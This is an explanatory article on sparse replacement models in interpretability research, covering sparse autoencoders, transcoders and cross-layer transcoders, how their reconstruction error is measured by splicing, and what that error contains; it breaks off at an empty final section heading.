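# Reconstruction error and error nodes: what sparse replacement models leave unexplained

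## Replacement models and the part they leave out

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does in terms of its internal computations. In one standard method, researchers record the numbers, called activations, that pass between the layers of a trained language model. They train a second network to approximate these activations as a combination of a few units, called features, each of which ideally matches a concept a person can name. They then study the approximation in place of the original. The part of the original activations that the approximation misses is the reconstruction error. Its size and content limit what studying the approximation can establish about the original model.

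### The residual stream and superposition

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. If x is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, then, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

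m = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

next x = m + MLP(m)

Each attention and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers before it. A researcher can therefore replace one of those outputs with an approximation and leave the rest of the model in place.

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The numbers in the middle are its neurons. Few neurons in language models seem to stand for a single concept. Most are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes interpretation much harder.

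The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition can fit far more features per dimension in high-dimensional spaces, because a space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

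Because the directions overlap a little, one active feature looks like faint activity in others, an effect called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand, in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two on-or-off features. A positive h means that the first feature is on, and a negative h means that the second is. If both are on, they cancel and h is 0, so anything that reads h will treat both as absent. When each feature is on independently with probability p, this mistake happens on a fraction p² of inputs, which is tiny for rare features. Sparse features can therefore share space with little interference, and results from compressed sensing show that one can often recover a sparse vector after squeezing it into fewer dimensions.

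If a layer works this way, the natural response is to learn a dictionary with many more directions than the layer has dimensions and to describe each activation as a sum of a few of them. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features still do not overlap.

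### Three kinds of sparse network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in an activation vector x from one place in the model and tries to give back the same vector. It has two halves:

a = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D a + c

The encoder E compares x with one detection direction per feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so most entries of a are exactly zero and the rest say how strongly their features are active. The decoder D holds a second direction for each feature, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant. The number of features is a choice of the researcher. It is often several times the width of x and can be far larger: Shi and colleagues mention an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. Training minimises

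‖x − x̂‖² + λ (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which penalizes the total activation of the features, and λ sets its weight. Researchers would prefer to penalize the number of active features, L0, but this count does not change when an activation changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They use the L1 penalty instead. Researchers also usually fix the length of each decoder direction at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activations smaller and the directions longer, without turning any features off.

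An SAE describes what a model represents at one point, but not how the next MLP transforms it. Tracing a feature before an MLP to a feature after it requires going through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the result holds only for the prompt studied. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt can show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would do the same on another prompt.

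Their solution, the transcoder, keeps the two formulas of the SAE and changes the target. It takes in the input m of an MLP layer and tries to reproduce the output MLP(m), so its loss is

‖MLP(m) − ŷ‖² + λ (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

Because the transcoder replaces the MLP's nonlinear step, the links between features are simple. At a single token position, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. Only the activation depends on the prompt, because the dot product is fixed by the weights. Transcoder features also seemed about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found an interpretable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and in 38 of 50 SAE features.

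The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at the AI company Anthropic, drops the restriction to one layer. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the third MLP's output, for instance, is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃ a₁ + D₂₃ a₂ + D₃₃ a₃

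where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are now the lists of feature activations at the first three layers, and D₁₃ is the decoder from the first layer to the third. A concept that matters at ten successive layers can then be one feature, where separate transcoders might need ten copies. The encoder uses JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and a sparsity penalty of

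λ tanh(c × length of the feature's decoder directions × its activation)

for every feature. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strongly active costs hardly anything more as it grows, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active features. CLTs are expensive. A model with L layers needs L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders, so the bill grows with the square of the depth. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

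### The reconstruction error and the price of sparsity

Write y for the vector that one of these networks has to reproduce (the activation itself for an SAE, an MLP output for the other two) and ŷ for its reconstruction. The reconstruction error is

e = y − ŷ

The reconstruction error is a vector of the same width as y, and it is different for every token.

A three-dimensional example shows where it comes from. Let y = (3, 2, 1), and let the dictionary contain the directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 0.8, −0.6), each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Suppose that only two features may be active. The best choice is d₁ with activation 3 and d₂ with activation 2:

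ŷ = 3 d₁ + 2 d₂ = (3, 1.2, 1.6)

e = y − ŷ = (0, 0.8, −0.6)

The squared length of e is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and that of y is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so the error accounts for 1/14, or about 7%, of the squared length of y. With d₁ alone, the share would be 5/14, or about 36%. With all three features active, it would be zero.

Reconstruction error is hard to eliminate without giving up sparsity. A combination of as many independent directions as the layer has dimensions can reproduce any activation exactly, but a description with thousands of active features per token is no easier to read than the neurons it was meant to replace. If only k features can be active at once, their sum must lie in a k-dimensional subspace. A large dictionary offers an enormous but finite number of these subspaces, and the error is zero only if every activation lies exactly in one of them. Nothing in ordinary language model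 training enforces this.

The L1 penalty adds further error. In the example, with no limit on the number of features but a penalty of λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest when each activation is 0.2 below its correct value, at 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8. The dictionary is perfect and all three features are active, yet the error still has a squared length of 0.12, because the lower penalty outweighs the slightly worse reconstruction. This effect is called shrinkage, and several designs avoid or reduce it. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. A gated SAE determines whether a feature is active separately from how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first step. Shi and colleagues report that most of the gated design's advantage came from better directions, and only a small part from removing shrinkage by itself. Whatever the design, the limit on active features remains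 a source of error.

To measure the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, Dunefsky and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders with different values of λ on GPT2-small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, and plotted the average number of active features against the damage to the model's predictions. Transcoders did as well as SAEs or better at every model size, but they also lost accuracy as they became sparser. One case study examined how GPT2-small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year, a task in which MLP 10 plays an important part. When the researchers switched off all but a few of that MLP's transcoder features or neurons, a handful of features preserved most of the model's performance, while far more neurons were needed for the same result. Even the full transcoder did not restore all of the performance. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that "the resulting error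 may lose key information", and leave a comparison of SAE errors with transcoder errors to later work.

The error looks larger when measured by length than by squared norm. In the worked example, e has 27% of the length of y but 7% of its squared norm. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) gives both kinds of figure for a chess model in which sparse networks replace both the attention layers and the MLPs. In every layer, the average length of the error was less than 0.3 times that of the original output, and the reconstructions explained more than 60% of the variance. Neither figure shows how much the missing part affects the model's behaviour. Researchers measure that by running the model with the reconstructions in place of the original outputs.

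### Two things called a replacement model

A replacement model is the original model with some of its parts, usually the MLP layers, replaced by sparse reconstructions, whose errors it does not correct. A local replacement model is specific to one prompt. It fixes the attention patterns and the normalization factors (which rescale activations) at their values from the original run and adds every reconstruction error back in, so its outputs match the original's exactly.

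The literature uses these names inconsistently. Barez and colleagues use "replacement model" for both, while *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the image generator FLUX.1 schnell, uses "full replacement model" for a version in which transcoders replace 32 MLPs, with no error correction. That version's images keep the original layout, object placement and general style, and differ mostly in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

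The distinction matters because errors accumulate in the uncorrected version. Once a reconstruction has replaced the first MLP, the second layer's encoder reads a residual stream that already contains the first layer's error, and it may not have been trained on such input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three ways of testing a replacement: one layer at a time, all layers with each encoder reading the original model's clean stream, and all layers with errors passing from each layer to the next. A replacement that exactly replicated each MLP's computation would score about the same on all three. Ameisen and colleagues report that the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, run without correction, picked the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

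The local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly on a given prompt because it adds corrections for whatever its features fail to reconstruct. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right, and the two models may still compute the output by different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. The corrections have no interpretation, and they appear in circuit diagrams as separate "error nodes".

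Other researchers try to avoid the second network by choosing a model's architecture or training so that its own parts are readable, for example by training it to build its output from named concepts. Such a model can be interpreted without a reconstruction, but it may still contain parts that nobody can explain. In both approaches, we can call whatever an interpretation leaves unexplained the remainder. Does the remainder put interpreting a model after training at a decisive disadvantage compared with building a model to be interpretable?

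## Measuring the loss when reconstructions are put into the model

Reconstruction error would hardly count against interpreting models after training if it made no difference to their predictions. To check whether it does, researchers first run the model on a text as usual and record its prediction at each position, which is a probability for every possible next token. Then they run it again on the same text, but replace the activation at the chosen layer with its reconstruction and let the later layers continue from there. Apart from rounding, any difference between the two sets of predictions comes from the reconstruction error.

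The increase in loss depends on which vector the reconstruction replaces. An SAE on the residual stream replaces everything that earlier layers have written at a position, while a transcoder replaces the output of one MLP and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. The same percentage of error will usually raise the loss more with the residual-stream SAE.

### The measures

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) describes the reconstruction itself and does not require a second run:

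FVU = (sum of ‖y − ŷ‖²) / (sum of ‖y − ȳ‖²)

Here ȳ is the average activation, and both sums run over a large sample of tokens. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0. One that always returns ȳ scores 1, and a worse one scores more than 1. Subtracting the average can change the result a lot. Suppose an activation is a single number, 9 on half of the tokens and 11 on the other half, and the reconstruction is always 10. The squared error is only 1% of the squared length of the activations (2 out of 202), but the FVU is 100% because the reconstruction captures none of the variation.

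The other measures compare predictions. Cross-entropy is the standard training loss of a language model:

CE = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came first, and so on for all T tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base 2 it is the bit (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The increase in cross-entropy is the spliced model's loss minus the original's. Raising e to the power of the loss in nats gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is hesitating. If splicing raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 nats, the perplexity rises by a factor of e^0.2, or 22%.

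Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can miss changes elsewhere. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole of the original prediction p with the whole of the spliced prediction q:

KL(p‖q) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

The KL divergence between the original and spliced models' predictions is 0 only if the predictions are identical. Suppose the next word in a sentence about a train journey is "Lyon". The original model gives Lyon 50%, Dijon 40% and Nice 10%, and the spliced model gives Lyon 50%, Dijon 10% and Nice 40%. The cross-entropy is unchanged because both models give Lyon 50%, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

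Top-1 agreement is the share of positions at which both models have the same most likely token. It is easy to understand but coarse. In the train example, the two models agree even though they differ a good deal about the alternatives. If the original model is split 51% to 49% between two tokens and the spliced model 49% to 51%, they disagree even though the KL divergence is less than 0.001 nats. Agreement therefore depends heavily on how many positions in the test text have two top tokens that are almost equally likely.

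A better reconstruction does not always give better predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built replacement models for Gemma 3 4B by keeping the most active neurons in each MLP and setting the others to zero. At first, the KL divergence was high and the FVU was above 1. They then trained one linear map per MLP to correct the pruned output, which brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders but left the FVU well above theirs. Adding further terms to the reconstruction reduced the FVU without improving the KL divergence.

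Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. The comparison slightly favours the linear map, because they trained it on KL divergence as well as FVU, over any transcoder trained on reconstruction alone. But it still shows that FVU is a poor predictor of how a splice will affect the model. Two errors of the same length can do very different amounts of damage, depending on whether later layers are sensitive to their directions.

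### Why loss recovered can look too good

Many papers report the loss recovered, which sets the damage from splicing against the damage from deleting the component altogether:

loss recovered = (CE_deleted − CE_spliced) / (CE_deleted − CE_original)

Deleting an activation usually means replacing it with zeros or with its average. The score is 100% if the spliced model has the same loss as the original, and 0% if the reconstruction is no better than deleting the activation.

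The problem with this score is that it depends on the baseline, which is the loss after deletion. In the example above, the original loss is 2.0 nats and the spliced loss is 2.2. If deletion raises the loss to 12, the reconstruction recovers 9.8 of 10 nats, or 98%. If deletion raises it only to 4, the same reconstruction recovers 1.8 of 2 nats, or 90%, although perplexity is 22% worse in both cases. Setting the residual stream to zero removes nearly all the model's information about a position, so high baseline losses are common for SAEs placed there, and even a mediocre reconstruction will score in the high nineties.

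The baseline can also make a harmless reconstruction look poor. If deleting a minor MLP raises the loss only from 2.00 to 2.05, a reconstruction that gives a loss of 2.01 recovers just 80% of that increase, even though it raises the loss by only 0.01. Scores for different layers or kinds of component are therefore hard to compare unless the paper also reports the losses themselves.

One can apply the same comparison to a whole model. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) compared a version of Pythia-410M trained to identify cell types with two modified copies, one with transcoders in place of all the MLPs and one with no MLPs. The transcoder copy had a somewhat higher loss than the original and a much lower loss than the copy without MLPs, which shows that the transcoders reproduce a substantial part of what the MLPs contribute. However,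 outperforming the copy without MLPs is a weak test, because a transformer trained with MLPs is unlikely to work well without them.

### Converting the loss into training compute

An increase in loss of 0.2 nats is hard for most readers to interpret, and its significance depends on the model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) proposed expressing the increase in terms of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Loss falls predictably as compute grows, so one can estimate how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the spliced one.

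The calculation needs a curve fitted to models of the same family, for instance

L(C) = E + k / C^α

where C is compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and k and α are fitted constants. If L is the original loss and L′ the spliced loss, the equivalent share of the original compute is

C′ / C = ((L − E) / (L′ − E))^(1/α)

If E = 1.5 and α = 0.15, for illustration, the share for a rise from 2.0 to 2.2 nats is (0.5/0.7)^6.67, or about 11%, so the spliced model is as weak as one trained with roughly a ninth of the compute. For a stronger model in the same family, whose loss rises from 1.7 to 1.9, the share is (0.2/0.4)^6.67, or about 1%. The same 0.2-nat rise is equivalent to a much larger cut in training compute for the stronger model, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute as a model approaches the floor.

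Gao and colleagues applied the measure to an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4. Putting the reconstructions into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. This 2024 figure covers one SAE at one place in a model that much stronger ones have since replaced, so it is best treated as a historical result. The 2026 tests described below report divergence, agreement or accuracy instead. Converting any of these into training compute requires the model's scaling curve, which few people outside the developer have.

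Even with the curve, the conversion can be misleading, because two models with the same average loss can fail in different ways. A model trained with less compute is worse in the ways that undertrained models usually are, while a spliced model might perform almost as well as the original model on most text and fail badly wherever its dictionary lacks a feature.

### Splicing at one layer

In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) spliced SAEs into the residual stream of Llama-3-8B at eight depths, one at a time, and tested the model on English web text. The original model's loss was 5.29 bits.

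| Layer of the splice | KL divergence (bits) | Top-1 agreement | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 15.72 |
| 8 | 11.14 | 0.0% | 15.15 |
| 12 | 7.70 | 14.7% | 12.13 |
| 16 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 10.72 |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 8.73 |
| 24 | 2.96 | 46.6% | 7.90 |
| 28 | 3.06 | 49.6% | 7.84 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 6.21 |

Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 16.97 bits, so the model did little better than that with a splice at layer 4 or layer 8. The splice at layer 28 has higher agreement and lower loss than the one at layer 24, but also higher KL divergence.

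The last row shows how the choice of baseline can make a result look better. With the loss of a uniform guess as the baseline instead of the deletion loss, the splice at layer 30 recovers 92% of the loss. Yet it changes the most likely token at a third of positions and raises perplexity by 89%. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also mixed every prediction equally with a uniform guess before computing the losses, which limits the loss from any single prediction.

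The dependence on depth could arise because reconstructions are worse in early layers or because the many layers that follow amplify a small error. To separate these causes, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and spliced runs after each subsequent layer. Splices at layers 4 and 8 started with a considerable difference, which grew sharply within one or two layers. Splices at layers 12 to 20 started closer to the original and diverged over more layers. From layer 24 on, the initial difference was small and hardly grew. Both causes therefore contributed to the dependence on depth.

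In one of their examples, the prompt states that every violinist is a musician, no musician is completely silent on stage, and Mira is a violinist. The model has to finish the conclusion that Mira is not completely "silent". With the splice at layer 12, the most likely next token was an exclamation mark. With the splice at layer 24, it was "silent" again, and the KL divergence was only 0.01. But on a similar prompt about whether an enzyme is insoluble, the model still got the answer wrong with the splice at layer 24.

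These figures probably overstate how bad SAEs are in general. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only a fixed number of the largest features in every SAE, whether or not it had been trained that way. An SAE that normally needs more features would lose part of its reconstruction. The trend is also not universal, since the results of the same procedure varied much less with depth in GPT-2 Small.

They also used the splice to derive a guarantee that, with enough samples, puts a ceiling on the original model's loss over all text of the same kind as the test sample. The ceiling adds up the spliced model's loss, the average gap between the two models, a penalty for inputs that need features unseen in a calibration sample, and a margin for chance. They asked only whether this ceiling lies below the loss of a uniform guess, a modest standard that half of the layers they tested failed. For splices at layers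 4 to 16 of Llama-3-8B, the ceiling would never fall below that loss, however large the sample. At layer 30, a sample of 10,000 sequences was enough.

### Splicing at every layer

For transcoders, we can write down how errors build up in a replacement model. Let m be the input that an MLP receives in the original model, and m + δ the input that its transcoder T receives in the replacement model, where δ is the disturbance inherited from earlier layers. The output then differs from the original by

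T(m + δ) − MLP(m) = [T(m) − MLP(m)] + [T(m + δ) − T(m)]

The first bracket is the ordinary reconstruction error with its sign reversed. The second is the change in the transcoder's output when its input is disturbed. Researchers normally compute FVU on the original model's activations, so it measures only the first. A small δ can switch a feature on or off if the feature's activation is close to its threshold, and the resulting change in output becomes part of the δ that the next layer receives. Attention adds to the problem because a disturbed stream can change which earlier positions a token attends to.

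Of the three tests in the previous section, only the one in which errors pass from layer to layer includes the second bracket, because δ is zero in the other two. One possible remedy is to train all the transcoders together, so that each learns to compensate for the others' errors. But *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which decomposes a small language model's weights instead of its activations, reports that methods trained end to end are less robust than its own when the test procedure differs from the training procedure. Transcoders trained together may learn to compensate for each other without each reproducing its own MLP, so a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the others.

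How far errors accumulate also depends on how much of the model researchers replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. CLIP's image network divides a picture into patches, gives each patch a vector, and adds one extra position, called [CLS], whose final vector summarises the image. The CLTs were trained on the original network's activations, but in the test their outputs fed into the following layers. When the CLTs replaced the MLP outputs at the [CLS] position only, accuracy stayed essentially at its original level, even with all twelve layers replaced. For one of the networks, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in a hundred categories, was between 61.3% and 61.7%. When the CLTs replaced the patch outputs as well, accuracy clearly fell, and replacing patches in early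 layers did the most harm. Replacing only the [CLS] outputs is a much easier test than replacing everything, because [CLS] can still draw on patches that the original MLPs processed.

### The whole-model results of 2025 and 2026

The best-known whole-model result for language models comes from the CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained. For the 18-layer model, the normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, the error was higher, at about 21.7%, even with 235 active features.

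The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an explained share of nearly 90%, but when run without correction, it matched the original model's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts.

The choice of prompts affects this figure. The prompts came from an open dataset, which Barez and colleagues identify as the Pile, a large public collection of text. Ameisen and colleagues kept only those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out "boring" tokens. Ordinary text contains many tokens that a model can predict with near certainty, such as the second half of a long name, and a replacement model would probably get most of them right too. Agreement on unfiltered text could therefore be well above 50%.

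Because the original model gets every selected prompt right, agreement with it on this set is the same as accuracy. The original scores 100% by selection, and the replacement scores 50%. Any other model, even an equally good one with different training data, would be at a disadvantage here because it would miss some of the tokens that the original happened to get right. The 50% is most useful for comparisons on the same prompts. In those comparisons, CLTs matched the original more often than separate transcoders for each layer did, and larger dictionaries did better than smaller ones.

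*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. It studies how four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, extract facts about a user from a conversation, decide whether to update them, and use them to answer questions. The replacement models used transcoders for every MLP layer and were tested on 50 prompts for each of the three tasks. Agreement averaged 98.7% for the smallest and largest models and 97.3% for the two in between, with KL divergences below 0.003. With 150 prompts per model, that is a difference of two prompts (148 matches versus 146).

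It is unclear whether this test measures the transcoders at all. Mao and colleagues trace circuits in a local replacement model, which adds the errors back, but they don't say whether they also added them back in the agreement test. If they did, only rounding could cause a mismatch, and a few near-ties changed by rounding would produce numbers much like the reported ones. If they didn't, the transcoders reproduce these models almost perfectly on these tasks, which would be remarkable. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the transcoders they examined for Qwen3-4B weak, which makes it more likely that the test included the errors, though they may have examined a different set.

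Mao and colleagues found no detectable circuit for extracting facts in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and they cite the 98.7% figure to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. That inference holds only if they ran the test without adding the errors back.

The prompts were also easier than those for the 18-layer model. Each follows a fixed template and ends partway through a structured answer, so the next token starts the content. In the updating task, the model chooses among ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE. With so few plausible continuations, the model with reconstructions put in will often predict the same token as the original.

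In the FLUX.1 schnell test mentioned earlier, *DifFRACT* clearly left out the error terms. It replaced the image and text MLPs in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in total. On the training data, the variance-normalized error was between 4% and 30% for the image transcoders and between 0.1% and 1.1% for the text transcoders. Over 512 prompts, the final latents (the compressed form of an image, before the model converts it to pixels) had an average cosine similarity of 0.784 with the original ones. For two vectors of equal length, this corresponds to a squared difference of 2 × (1 − 0.784), or 43% of the squared length. That is more than the error of any single transcoder, but it was measured after 16 blocks of replacements and four passes through the network, each starting from the result of the last.

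The remaining 41 blocks of FLUX kept their original MLPs, so this tests a partial replacement. The similarity of 0.784 is also hard to judge without a baseline, such as the similarity that remains after deleting the same 32 MLPs.

The 50%, the 98.7% and the 0.784 therefore cannot be ranked. The FLUX and 18-layer tests both ran without correction, but the first measures image similarity and the second counts matching tokens. The Qwen3 and 18-layer tests both count matching tokens, but their prompts differ greatly in difficulty, and the Qwen3 test may have included error terms. The rise from 50% in 2025 to 98.7% in 2026 therefore does not establish progress. Showing progress would require running both kinds of transcoder without correction on the same model and the same text, and reporting the increase in cross-entropy alongside the token agreement.

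## What the reconstruction error contains

The reconstruction error could be noise that does not affect the model's output, features that the dictionary has not learned, or distortion that the dictionary adds. Researchers could safely leave noise out of an explanation, but they would need a larger dictionary to capture missing features and a different kind of dictionary to avoid distortion.

### Rare features as "dark matter"

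The term "dark matter" comes from a short, informal note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Anthropic had trained an SAE with 13 million features on one of its Claude models. The SAE had features for neighbourhoods of San Francisco but none for the small coffee shops and street intersections that Claude could also answer questions about. Olah guessed that each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, which suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the SAE, most of them extremely rare. He compared dictionary learning to a telescope that shows only the brightest stars. Unless someone finds a much more efficient method, it may remain impossible to extract features below a certain frequency.

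A rough calculation shows how much these features could add to the error. Suppose a model has 1.3 billion features, all equally strong when active, and that the k-th most common is active 1/k as often as the most common. A dictionary of the 13 million most common features would then miss 21% of all feature activations and, if the directions are nearly perpendicular, about 21% of the squared length of the activations. A dictionary ten times as large would miss 11%. The error would keep falling as dictionaries grew, but each further reduction would take many more features than the last.

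Olah noted that rare features matter less on average. For a prompt about one particular coffee shop, though, the missing feature could be the most important one.

Even a dictionary large enough to hold every feature may miss the rare ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. Shi and colleagues report that the experiment used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and dictionaries of exactly 3,200 features, and that nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The artificial features had random, unrelated directions, so the recovery rate in a real model may be very different.

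*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) also provides some evidence from a real model. It used an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on chat conversations, to describe the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Inputs unlike the training data needed more features and often had a larger reconstruction error. This is consistent with the dictionary lacking features for unfamiliar text, although the encoder may also choose badly among the features it has.

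### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used Olah's term "dark matter" for the whole reconstruction error and measured how much of it a linear function of the original activation could predict. They used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted the function on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. They scored the predictions by R², the share of variance they explain.

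They first predicted the squared length of the error, a single number for each token, from the activation. R² was between 70% and 95% in the paper's main results, although the figure in its abstract is more than 90%. Simpler predictors, such as the number of active features or the length of the activation, did much worse. Token identity was a better predictor than the activation only in the first few layers.

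A linear function can exactly predict the squared length of activations that are sums of perpendicular on-or-off features. For example, if there are two such features with strengths 2 and 3, the possible nonzero activations are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), with squared lengths 4, 9 and 13. Multiplying the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 3 and adding the results gives these squared lengths. The same method works approximately for many features that are nearly perpendicular and rarely active together. If the error is largely a sum of such features, which the dictionary has not yet learned, its squared length should be predictable too.

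Engels and colleagues then predicted the error vector itself. R² ranged from 15% to 72%, which the abstract summarises as about half. R² was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features. Shi and colleagues point out that this R² is an average of the scores for each coordinate. It can differ from the share of the total error predicted, because some coordinates vary more than others.

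The three-direction example from the first section shows what a predictable error vector could mean. There, the error was the part of the activation along d₃. If the dictionary simply had no d₃, the error would always be

e = (y · d₃) d₃

which is a linear function of y. If the dictionary had all three directions but dropped whichever was weakest on each token, the missing direction would change from token to token, and no linear function could predict the error exactly.

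Shrinkage could also make the error predictable, because an error that is a fixed fraction of the activation is a linear function of it. The predicted error would then point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

### The split into linear and nonlinear error

The second regression divides the reconstruction error into two parts:

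linear error = B x

nonlinear error = e − B x

where B is the fitted matrix (the regressions also include a constant, left out here). Engels and colleagues compared these parts across SAEs with different numbers of features but about 60 active features each. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. The same was true on individual tokens. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell slightly.

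Shi and colleagues report a curve fitted to the total error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In this fit, a dictionary of 16,000 features leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, and one of a million features leaves about 22%. The curve levels off at 18.6% as the dictionary grows.

Engels and colleagues use these results to divide the error into three parts. The first part falls as the dictionary grows, and they attribute it to absent features, which the dictionary has not learned yet. The second is linear error that they infer would remain at any dictionary size, because the curve levels off above the nonlinear error. The third is the nonlinear error. This division assumes that both trends continue beyond the largest dictionaries tested, so the floor of 18.6% is an extrapolation.

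Larger dictionaries also had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error well, though less well as the difference in size grew. This suggests that much of the error has a cause that persists as the dictionary grows. If rare features were the only cause, a larger dictionary would presumably remove the error on some tokens and leave it on others.

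### Four tests of the nonlinear part

The split would tell us little if the two parts behaved alike, so Engels and colleagues compared them in four ways.

They first repeated the length prediction on each part of the error, across 329 SAEs. A linear function predicted the squared length of the original activation almost perfectly, but it did notably worse on the nonlinear error than on the linear error. By the argument about perpendicular features, this suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

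They then took the error from one 16,000-feature SAE, whose linear and nonlinear parts were about the same size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The new SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear error and 54% for the linear error. To compare interpretability, they had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each feature from example texts and use it to predict where else the feature would be active. Its predictions were about five percentage points better for features from the linear error. Both differences are small. If the linear error consisted mainly of ordinary missing features, one might expect a new SAE to explain much more than 46% of its variance.

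In the third comparison, adding the size of the nonlinear error to the prediction of a larger SAE's error on each token reduced the prediction's unexplained variance by up to 5%. Knowing the nonlinear error as well as the total error therefore makes it slightly easier to predict which tokens will remain difficult.

In the last test, they put the SAE's reconstruction plus only one part of the error back into the model, and measured how much of the increase in cross-entropy disappeared. Each part's recovery was roughly proportional to its size, with the linear part perhaps recovering slightly more. When the two parts are equally large, each accounts for roughly half of the increase, so the nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions.

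### Two attempts to reduce it

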